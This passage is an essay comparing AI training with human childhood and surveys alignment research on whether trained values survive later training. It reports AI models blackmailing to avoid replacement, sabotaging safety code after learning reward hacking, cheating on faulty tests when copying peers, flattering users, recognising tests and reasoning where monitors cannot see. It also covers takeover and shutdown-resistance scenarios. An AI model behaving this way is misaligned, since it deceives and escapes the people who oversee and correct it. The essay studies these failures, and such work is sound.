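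Civilization is a better comparison than childhood for the jump to superhuman ability, but it gives less reason for optimism. Childhood better resembles the earlier period, when a single learner is still less capable than the people training it. Civilization's values had the support of much the same inborn drives in every generation, which an AI's values might lack. Civilization also grew over thousands of years, with no outside supervisor trying to shape it. Neither comparison involves people raising a mind much more capable than their own. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky points out that, as far as we know, nothing vastly more capable than humans has ever existed.

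## How AI training differs from a childhood

An AI has to acquire values before it can keep them through a jump in ability, and it acquires them differently from a child. Some of the differences favor the optimists, but each of them also makes evidence from childhood less relevant to AI.

### Who supplies the reward

A child's brain produces its own rewards. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes one part of the brain that learns and another, the steering subsystem, that generates the signals guiding the learning. The steering subsystem needs its own senses to do this, including the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system separate from the visual cortex. A chick can therefore find it rewarding to follow its parent before it has learned much about the world.

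A language model has no built-in part that calculates reward. In post-training, a program outside the network does this from rules, people's ratings or another model's judgments. Pope and Belrose write that with AIs "we are the innate reward system." In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes writes that he can't make sense of this line for an AI that learns the way a brain does, and isn't quite sure what it means even for language models. Belrose has explained that she and Pope meant only that developers directly update the AI's circuitry. That claim is about how precisely developers can change a network and doesn't address what an inborn reward responds to.

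Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, thinks some human rewards depend on a person's own thoughts, and he calls the most important of these Approval Reward. Suppose a girl shows her friend Zoe a drawing. The girl feels good if Zoe looks pleased and bad if Zoe looks annoyed. After a while, she has the same feelings when Zoe is absent and she only imagines Zoe's reaction. She can then be proud of handing in a lost purse even if nobody finds out. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting to be noticed following rules.

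Approval Reward would explain why some toddlers in Kochanska's studies left the forbidden toys alone after their mothers had gone. But it is still a hypothesis about small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls the question of what code would produce good social motives unsolved.

Developers can design an AI's external reward without a taste for revenge, and they can replace a reward that works badly, whereas parents cannot replace a child's drives. This is a reason for optimism about what developers can aim for. But an external reward can respond only to what a person or program can check, which is a reason for pessimism about what an AI does unobserved.

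### Precision

Gradient descent changes each of a network's adjustable numbers, or weights, by a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L, the loss, measures how badly the network did, and ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate, η, is a small number that keeps each change small. If ∂L/∂w is 0.5 and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The algorithm does this for billions of weights at once. By contrast, a parent who says "don't hit your brother" can change the child's brain only through what the child hears, and only if the child is listening.

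Pope and Belrose think gradient descent is precise enough that it would remove even hidden malice. If a network contained a secret plan to kill its developers, the circuitry for the plan would contribute nothing to the network's performance, so training would convert that circuitry to something useful.

Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of unrelated thoughts. He suspects this is because brains edit desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent. If so, his example is a warning about future AI that learns like a brain, and doesn't count against Pope and Belrose's claim about language models.

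Their claim has a different weakness. The formula's only measure of success is L, the loss. If a hidden plan makes no difference to the loss during training, the rule puts little or no pressure on the weights that encode it. If the plan leads the network to behave well until it is free to act, it lowers the loss, and training could strengthen it. Gradient descent adjusts weights precisely, but only according to what developers measure, and they can't yet measure what a network would do with real power.

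Developers can also have a model's weights without understanding them. Byrnes points out that if an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain why fairly soon, whereas explaining why a language model wrote "apple" instead of "banana" could take decades. Pope replies, in a comment on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, that direct access to the weights gives developers better control even if they have no idea how the system works. He is right about the behavior they train, but if they don't understand the system, they can't tell what else the training changed.

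Developers probably gain more from being able to repeat experiments. They can copy a model, put it through thousands of simulated temptations, reset it and try a different method, while parents get one attempt per child. Soares expects this to work less well as models improve, because a capable system has many ways to tell a simulated opportunity from a real one.

### Imitation

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, uses skateboarding to explain why children and language models imitate so differently. A boy may take up skateboarding if he admires an older skateboarder, and may be less likely to if he despises him. Watching gives the boy sights and sounds, but to skate he has to send commands to his own muscles, and no simple rule converts what he sees and hears into those commands. He has to want to copy the skater, and Byrnes traces that desire to rewards.

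In pretraining, a network shown the letter "a" after a passage of text becomes more likely to produce "a" after that passage. Because the network outputs what it predicts, it imitates people without needing a motive to.

Byrnes credits imitation with about 99 percent of what the language models of 2025 could do. He illustrates this with rough guesses about a difficult proof. An untrained network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing it correctly. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1 percent, human ratings to 1 percent, and rewards for verifiably correct answers to 30 percent. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, pretraining adds about 156 bits and the later stages add about 8. Pretraining then accounts for 95 percent of the improvement, although the model is of little use for proofs until the last stage.

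This favors the optimists, because a model learns good conduct along with the rest of human behavior. When someone in a book or an online discussion is kind, the kindness is seldom part of a plot, so a model that imitates kind people will mostly be kind in the same way. Suppose that, of 100 patterns of behavior a pretrained model might show, 40 are rude or incoherent, 54 are kind and stay kind, and 6 are kind only until betrayal would pay off. If training on human ratings eliminates the 40, then 90 percent of the remaining patterns are reliably kind and 10 percent are treacherous. The ratio of reliable to treacherous patterns was already nine to one before the ratings, which don't change it because both kinds look the same to a rater.

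Byrnes thinks that training for success at difficult tasks makes the ratio worse, because it favors whatever works. His evidence included reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. Some of this behavior came from faulty tasks that rewarded cheating, and developers can fix those tasks. But his estimate for imitation may be out of date. Models have since proved theorems that no person had proved, so rewards for success may now contribute more, which by his reasoning should worry people more.

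Even where imitation helps, it changes the optimists' argument, because a language model that copies the conduct of people whose values have already formed can benefit from human upbringings without going through anything like one. Copied behavior may also work differently in a new setting. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares imagines training an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might reason just as he would, conclude that it isn't human, and set out to discover what it really wants. The same habits of thought could then lead it to choices von Neumann would never have made, because the AI had different motives.

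### What comes first

A toddler gets upset when her mother cries, long before the child can explain what a promise is. A language model, by contrast, has usually learned most of its facts, including a great deal about poisons, tax law and how liars behave, before developers start to train its character.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this order has an advantage. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, he argues that concepts such as honesty and harmlessness are more likely to shape models' motives because models learn them so early. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it.

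The drawback of learning facts first is that a model that understands honesty can also understand training. If it already had some other aim, it could behave well to stop training from changing that aim, which is not why a two-year-old hands over a toy. Learning facts first makes it easier to direct training at the right concept, but it also makes good behavior weaker evidence that the training worked. Childhood can't show how serious this problem is, because children start to care about people before they are capable of this strategy.

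The reversed order, in which an AI gains knowledge before values, doesn't refute Pope's claim that an AI will be aligned before it is dangerous. His claim requires values to start guiding the system's decisions before it can do enormous harm, and a system can know many facts without being able to do such harm. Developers can also change the order by including moral material in pretraining.

### Learning after training

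Thinking about a hard scientific question for ten minutes slightly changes a person's brain, and what she works out in the first five minutes helps her in the next five. A language model in ordinary use can also build on its earlier steps, but it does so by rereading what it has written so far. Its weights stay the same unless the developer later uses the conversation for training.

Fixed weights protect a model from the slow drift that the long-term studies found in people, so users can't permanently change it by flattering or bullying it. But the argument from childhood is about values that persist as capability grows, and a model with fixed weights isn't becoming more capable. Developers make models more capable by retraining them or building successors, and they may adjust every weight within weeks. Adults seem to keep their values partly because their learning has slowed, but a model's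 values may have no comparable protection during retraining.

Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to learn continuously, as brains do. A safety test would then start to go out of date as soon as the system learned something new. Belrose replies that developers can let test copies keep learning in various environments and observe the results. This should reveal common kinds of drift, but it can't reproduce years of experience or the effect of discoveries that nobody has made yet.

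A very capable AI might also protect its values more deliberately than people do. Byrnes observes that people are fairly relaxed about changing their minds, which he attributes to Approval Reward. They mostly want to have whatever desires would impress the people they admire, and those desires can change. An AI without that reward whose goal was to cure cancer would have a reason to keep that goal until it found a cure, because losing the goal would make a cure less likely. Its values could then be far more stable than any child's, which would be excellent if developers had got them right but would make mistakes very hard to correct if they hadn't.

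### What corrects a mistake

A later argument gives a more detailed version of Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals. It starts from the observation that training always leaves some mistakes, and concerns what would correct them afterwards.

Suppose training has given a model two bad habits. It tends to begin the answer to any logarithm with the digit 2, and it flatters the people who rate its work. An engineer asks it to help design a suspension bridge, and the work requires the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, about 3.7. The model writes 2.7, the logarithm of 500. Results calculated from this may be wrong by a factor of ten, and the simulated bridge collapses in a storm. Since the model is trying to design a bridge that stands, it has a reason to look for the error and a good chance of finding it.

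Next, a user asks the model for its opinion of a business plan with serious flaws. The model praises the plan, and the delighted user rates the response highly. There is no failed calculation to show that the praise was wrong. If the model later examined its own habits, it would have to judge the flattery by its existing values, which might include pleasing people. It might give up flattery to be honest, or give up honesty to keep pleasing people.

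Training also teaches skill more readily than good conduct. Almost any task, even a badly designed one, teaches some skill, because fooling a faulty grader takes skill too. But a task teaches good conduct only if people have correctly marked which conduct is good. Concern for others might even be a handicap. A system that considered whether solving ten million calculus problems was a good use of its time could score slightly worse than one that just solved them.

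The contrast between errors of ability and errors of value is slightly overstated. Errors of ability are corrected only when their consequences reach the system and it recognizes them. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, mistook its own error in Epoch's experiment for a discovery. Errors of value can also have visible consequences. The user's business may fail, and he may come back angry. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. But people had to notice the flattery and judge it a fault, which fits the argument, and they might have tolerated subtler flattery that they enjoyed.

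Children, too, seem better able to correct factual errors on their own than moral ones. A boy who thinks that seven times eight is 54 can discover his mistake by counting seven rows of eight tiles. If he learns that praising his grandmother's terrible soup gets him sweets, he has no similar test to show him that the habit is wrong. Other people have to correct him, perhaps a sister who calls him a creep or friends who stop believing his compliments. He might also feel ashamed when he imagines what they would think. But Approval Reward could just as easily strengthen the habit, because his grandmother's pleasure is itself rewarding. When nearly everyone around a child shares a moral error, the child usually grows up with it, as many white Americans once grew up opposing interracial marriage.

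Children escape the problem because they spend their whole lives among people who are about as powerful as they are and can object to what they do, not because their values correct themselves. While an AI is weak, its developers can correct it much more thoroughly than a sister can correct her brother. That correction stops once the developers can no longer recognize the AI's errors, or once it can prevent them from acting, but its abilities keep improving through contact with the world. Of all the differences between AI training and childhood, this one best supports the pessimists' case.

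### Whether nurture can outweigh nature

Some people think developers should make training more like a childhood. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri (2023) imagines an AI that grows up with a loving mother and learns to play well with its peers. He argues that for a sufficiently capable system, nurture (its training data and procedure) matters more than nature (its chips, learning algorithm and architecture).

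Viteri reasons that few kinds of mind work well, so competent minds should come to resemble one another. Networks trained to recognize images, for example, tend to develop similar internal detectors for curves. He expects values to converge too, since they are made of concepts. If octopuses had invented modern AI, they would first have needed chip factories, worldwide supply chains and a way to agree on prices. He thinks the vast cooperation this required would have left them with reasonably human values. He concludes that alignment researchers should think of themselves as good parents and adapt the methods that produce kind, joyful and wise people.

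His argument has a large gap, which he acknowledges. A civilization devoted to making paperclips might cooperate internally just as well, and he leaves that case to a later essay. He also doubts that the pressure towards good values would work soon enough. An AI could become smart before it becomes wise, and later regret "teenage years" in which it killed people.

In the comments, Byrnes asks what would happen if a loving family raised a rock. When Viteri says he is talking about AI, Byrnes proposes a program that wanders around the family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays chess against itself for ten years. The program doesn't have a childhood, even though it lives with a family, because it doesn't respond to them as a child would. Most children play with others because they want to, and something would have to give Viteri's AI that motive.

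Training an AI to predict what happens in a family's house wouldn't teach it to express its own needs. If the mother said "How are", the AI would finish her sentence. It would learn to expect the words "I'm hungry" from a hungry person, but it would have no reason to say them when its own energy was low.

Viteri accepts that programmers have to build something in, but thinks it can be very little. In his proposal, a model repeatedly receives an observation, updates a summary of its situation and chooses an action. Training improves its predictions of what it will observe, and he expects it to act in ways that make its surroundings more predictable. In what he calls a kindergarten phase, several models would exchange messages, and those that communicated honestly would learn more because others would be willing to talk to them. Another commenter asks why such a model wouldn't break its own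 sensors, since a blank screen is the easiest thing to predict. Byrnes objects that if the models were first trained on internet text, any human-like behavior could come from imitation.

Viteri concedes that his prediction about how the model would act could be wrong, and without an experiment Byrnes's argument is stronger. The twin and adoption studies can't support the proposal, since every child in them had a human brain. A weaker version of Viteri's claim is still plausible. Two language models with the same architecture can behave very differently after different training, so nurture matters a great deal once a developer has chosen a learner that responds to it in the right way.

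### How human-like an AI has to be

If training can't reproduce a childhood, AI systems may end up with motives unlike any person's. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods will give an AI a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system acting on them would take over, kill everyone, and create a world that people would find worthless.

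Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange, and that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with unlimited power would be a disaster. But he thinks developers can aim for something less demanding, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to take rogue actions such as resisting shutdown. For that, the motives that matter most are about actions rather than outcomes. An honest woman will refuse to lie today even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies next year, because she isn't trying to minimize the number of lies. An AI could reject rogue actions in a similar way.

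Its reasons for rejecting them wouldn't have to be human. Carlsmith compares such an AI to programs that classify images. Certain altered pictures fool these programs but would never fool a person, yet the programs can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those they trained on. He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for an AI, so the slightest interest in power would be enough to make it try. If developers limit its opportunities, an attempt could fail, and a moderate aversion to rogue behavior might outweigh a weak interest in power.

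This is a good answer for systems somewhat more capable than people, the kind Carlsmith mainly has in mind, but it is less convincing for an AI with many routes to power. If a company tells such an AI to make money without breaking the law, the AI may find a terrible but legal method that nobody thought to prohibit. Strange motives also make it harder to predict which new cases the AI will get wrong. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in AI smarter than people, and hopes to use earlier systems to find a better approach.

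Carlsmith's standard for an AI also differs from parents' standard for a child. He wants an AI to let people switch it off or rewrite its values, and he notes that humans generally resist both. An AI trained by exactly copying a perfect upbringing would therefore still fall short of his standard.

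## Training experiments: whether an AI's values outlast later training

Researchers can test the argument from childhood directly on language models. Since 2025, several teams have trained models to hold certain values, trained them further on something else, and then given them reasons to act against those values. The teams judge a model's values by what it does, though in the simplest experiments it only picks one of two written answers.

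### Values introduced during pretraining

Much of the text about AI that language models are trained on describes machines that deceive people or turn on them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding stories about well-behaved AI would make a model behave better. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For one model, about 1 percent of the text consisted of invented articles and stories in which an AI behaved well when it could have, for example, avoided being shut down or deceived its developers. The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a good option and a bad but useful one. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45 percent of the time, and the model trained on the stories chose it 9 percent of the time. On scenarios from other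 sources, which the stories did not cover, the figures were 40 and 6 percent.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When the prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the ordinary model then chose the bad option 34 percent of the time and the other model 9 percent. The effect of the early training therefore lasted, but the training may not have needed to happen early. A model trained on a tenth as many stories, right at the end of pretraining, chose the bad option 15 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13 percent for a model trained on them throughout.

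Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing mattered much more. They added short comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant judged the text in the first person, using a written set of principles. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and others were trained on the same comments only at the end. The researchers measured which option the models favored in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Among models with 3 billion parameters, those trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. Among smaller models, trained with roughly a ninth as much computation, the difference was about 4 points. The benefit of starting early was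 greater in the larger models, which is encouraging for the optimists.

The two teams used different material and different tests, which may explain why they disagree about timing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* agrees better with earlier research. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that more fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) quickly erases behavior from earlier fine-tuning, while behavior from pretraining is far more robust.

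Minder and colleagues also trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. This weakened the values of every model, but those that had seen the comments from the start still did better than the others. The models' refusals of dangerous requests weakened much more. Direct requests for harmful help succeeded about 2 percent of the time before the chemistry training. Afterward they succeeded 20 to 60 percent of the time, even with the models that had seen the comments from the start. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry material prevented nearly all of this damage. People get such reminders all the time from friends and colleagues, which may be one reason their values seem more stable.

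### When later training rewards something else

Developers usually follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning on hard problems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of whether training on stories about AI still affects a model after that. The researchers used the stories that Tice's team had published and a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They added a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, in which they trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three copies then learned to solve problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

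On questions like those in the documents, the copies still ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AI first. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on documents about good AI and bad AI usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on documents about good AI. When the copies worked as agents, for example on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

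OpenAI suggests that reading about either kind of AI may have made the models more alert to the issue. Scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved during the reinforcement learning, so getting better at mathematics and programming did not make the models generally worse behaved. But the improvement didn't depend on which values the models had read about earlier, whereas the argument from childhood would predict that it did.

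Later training can weaken an AI's values more when it directly conflicts with earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to crews. The AI can follow a Charter, which favors qualified crews that have had little work lately, or hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the Charter. The model then practised on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, it followed the Charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the practice assignments with ones that favored the cheapest crew, it followed the Charter only 13 percent of the time.

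A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers changed in the same way, though less, when 164 examples favored the Charter, so greed alone doesn't explain the result. The model that now hired the cheapest crew still endorsed the Charter in conversation about as much as before, like the children who said they should share their stickers equally and then kept most of them. A smaller model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the Charter and hired the cheapest crew anyway.

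Few people would abandon a principle they had studied for years because of 164 business decisions. But the experiment may exaggerate how fragile values are. Nothing in the other practice assignments showed whether the job was to be fair or to save money, so a sensible learner might treat the 164 exceptions as the only evidence of which goal mattered. The Charter was also an arbitrary rule about fictional ships. Honesty appears throughout human writing, so a few contrary examples might have less effect on it.

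### How far good training spreads

Developers, like parents, can't demonstrate the right behavior in every situation, so they need the values they teach to generalize. Anthropic studied this after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of tests that tempted it to commit blackmail or sabotage or to frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

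The researchers' best dataset consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Although these conversations did not resemble the tests, three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that did, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. This fits Hoffman's view that explanations help children internalize norms. The experiment is stronger evidence than most research on parents because the researchers chose each model's training data.

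The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that stage rewarded harmless behavior and so reinforced the earlier training. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse in one test when the prompt gave it a different name, a finding with no obvious parallel in childhood.

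OpenAI researchers found that rewards can have broad effects too. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. It did better than a model given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no such gains, so the improvement depended more on what was rewarded than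 on the topics.

The researchers then tried to spoil the model by training it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misaligned behavior fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. This looks like the persistence the optimists expect, but the comparison model had not been through this reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't tell whether rewarding good traits protected their model or whether any long course of reinforcement learning would have.

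Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, however, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The experiments are consistent with this. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, the model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than the next models did. Some kinds of training evidently do generalize widely, but developers mostly find out which ones by trying them.

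### When a bad lesson spreads

Bad behavior learned in one narrow task can also spread to others. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes praised Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans said that nobody fully understands it but that the model is probably playing a character. Human writing contains few people who secretly sabotage code but otherwise behave well, so it may be easier for the model to become a generally nasty assistant.

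Even harmless data can have this effect. Evans's team trained a model on 90 innocuous facts that together matched Adolf Hitler, such as his favorite composer. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, which were not among the facts.

People aren't usually like this. Many of the teenagers in the Dunedin study stole or skipped school, but most teenagers who shoplift don't also adopt fascist views. A model's bad behavior may also appear only when certain topics come up. Qureshi describes an experiment in which Evans's team trained a model on a mix of recipes for poisonous seafood and ordinary recipes for other food. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A safety test with no questions about the sea would have missed this behavior.

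Good values from pretraining don't necessarily protect a model. Tice and colleagues found that their stories did not prevent emergent misalignment.

The strongest evidence against the optimists is a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, because the harm came from training meant to make a model more capable. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. At about the same time, it started to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary corrective training improved its behavior in conversation, but much of the misbehavior remained when it acted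 as an agent.

One simple remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated but became much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Children make a similar distinction when they learn that bluffing is fine in a card game. So learning to program doesn't have to damage a model's values, but developers have to notice what their tasks reward and how the model interprets those rewards. Training that rewards cheating, like a school that accidentally gives top marks for it, is also a poor test of whether honesty lasts.

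Evans thinks a little good training could spread the same way as a little bad training. He also points out that developers need much more than a general tendency to behave well. If a model has a billion users and one in a thousand encounters seriously bad behavior, a million people are affected.

### Agents that copy one another

A model's behavior can change without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated. When the record showed only honest work, 4 percent did.

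Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from using it. In one experiment an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents who saw those rejected attempts cheated anyway. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents warned that the test was faulty, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when the honest agents kept quiet.

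People also follow other people's example, like the students in Zurich who gave less when others gave less. But the agents had an explicit rule and nothing personal to gain, so a jump from under 10 percent to 94 percent suggests that their honesty was very shallow. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The agents' weights never changed, which limits what the experiment can show about lasting values. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect. People can't escape a bad influence so easily. But if a developer used the accepted work to train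 the next model, that model could permanently learn to cheat.

### New versions and tests that models recognize

Companies give each new model many of the same alignment tests as the last one. These repeated tests are the closest thing to a long-term study of AI values. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured beneficial traits in OpenAI's models and found improvement from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, though openness to correction remained a relative weakness. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file.

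More capable models haven't become obviously worse behaved, which is reassuring. But developers give each version new alignment training and improve their methods between versions, so steady scores show that they can keep producing well-behaved models. The scores compare different versions rather than following one model through later training, so they can't show that its values would last on their own.

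Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misaligned behavior on Anthropic's tests, but had realized when it was being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than the previous model did.

Two models with the same score could therefore behave very differently. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 4 percent of the situations it thinks are real and never in a test it recognizes. If it recognizes half of its tests, it will misbehave in 2 percent of them. A newer model that recognizes 90 percent of its tests will also score 2 percent if it misbehaves in 20 percent of the situations it thinks are real, five times the older model's rate. The toddlers whom Kochanska left alone with forbidden toys may have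 suspected that their mothers would find out, but unlike the models, they didn't know about obedience experiments.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using real conversations. Sixteen of the 53 tests in Jagadeesh's study drew on data from actual use, and the model trained on good traits did better on 14 of them, so recognizing artificial tests probably doesn't explain all its gains. But ordinary users rarely give a model the chance to escape its developers' control, so real conversations can't show what it would do if it had that chance. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and Anthropic's interpretability team is now putting more effort into monitoring what happens inside the network.

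### How much more capable the models became

None of these experiments follows a value while a model's abilities grow anywhere near as much as a child's do. The chemistry lessons and ship assignments taught small, specific skills. Minder's larger and smaller models were trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when one model grows. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), AI agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, but the company did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

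OpenAI's midtraining experiment probably involved the largest gain in ability after the values were in place, and the effect of those early values mostly faded outside familiar questions. In Anthropic's experiment the effect lasted, but the later training rewarded good behavior. This roughly fits Byrnes's account of people, in which childhood habits last if they stay rewarding. With so few studies, though, the difference could easily come from the documents each company used or from how much training followed.

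A better test would start with a model that can barely program, give it a value such as honesty, and then teach it only programming and mathematics until it outperformed experts. Researchers would have to tempt it to abandon that value in situations it could not have understood at the start, without letting it realize they were watching. Companies have little reason to leave a model's values alone for that long, and doing so with a very powerful model would be dangerous. Researchers could instead use models that stay below human ability, with weaker models as their supervisors. This would show whether a model's values survive when it outgrows its supervisors, and people could still check the result.
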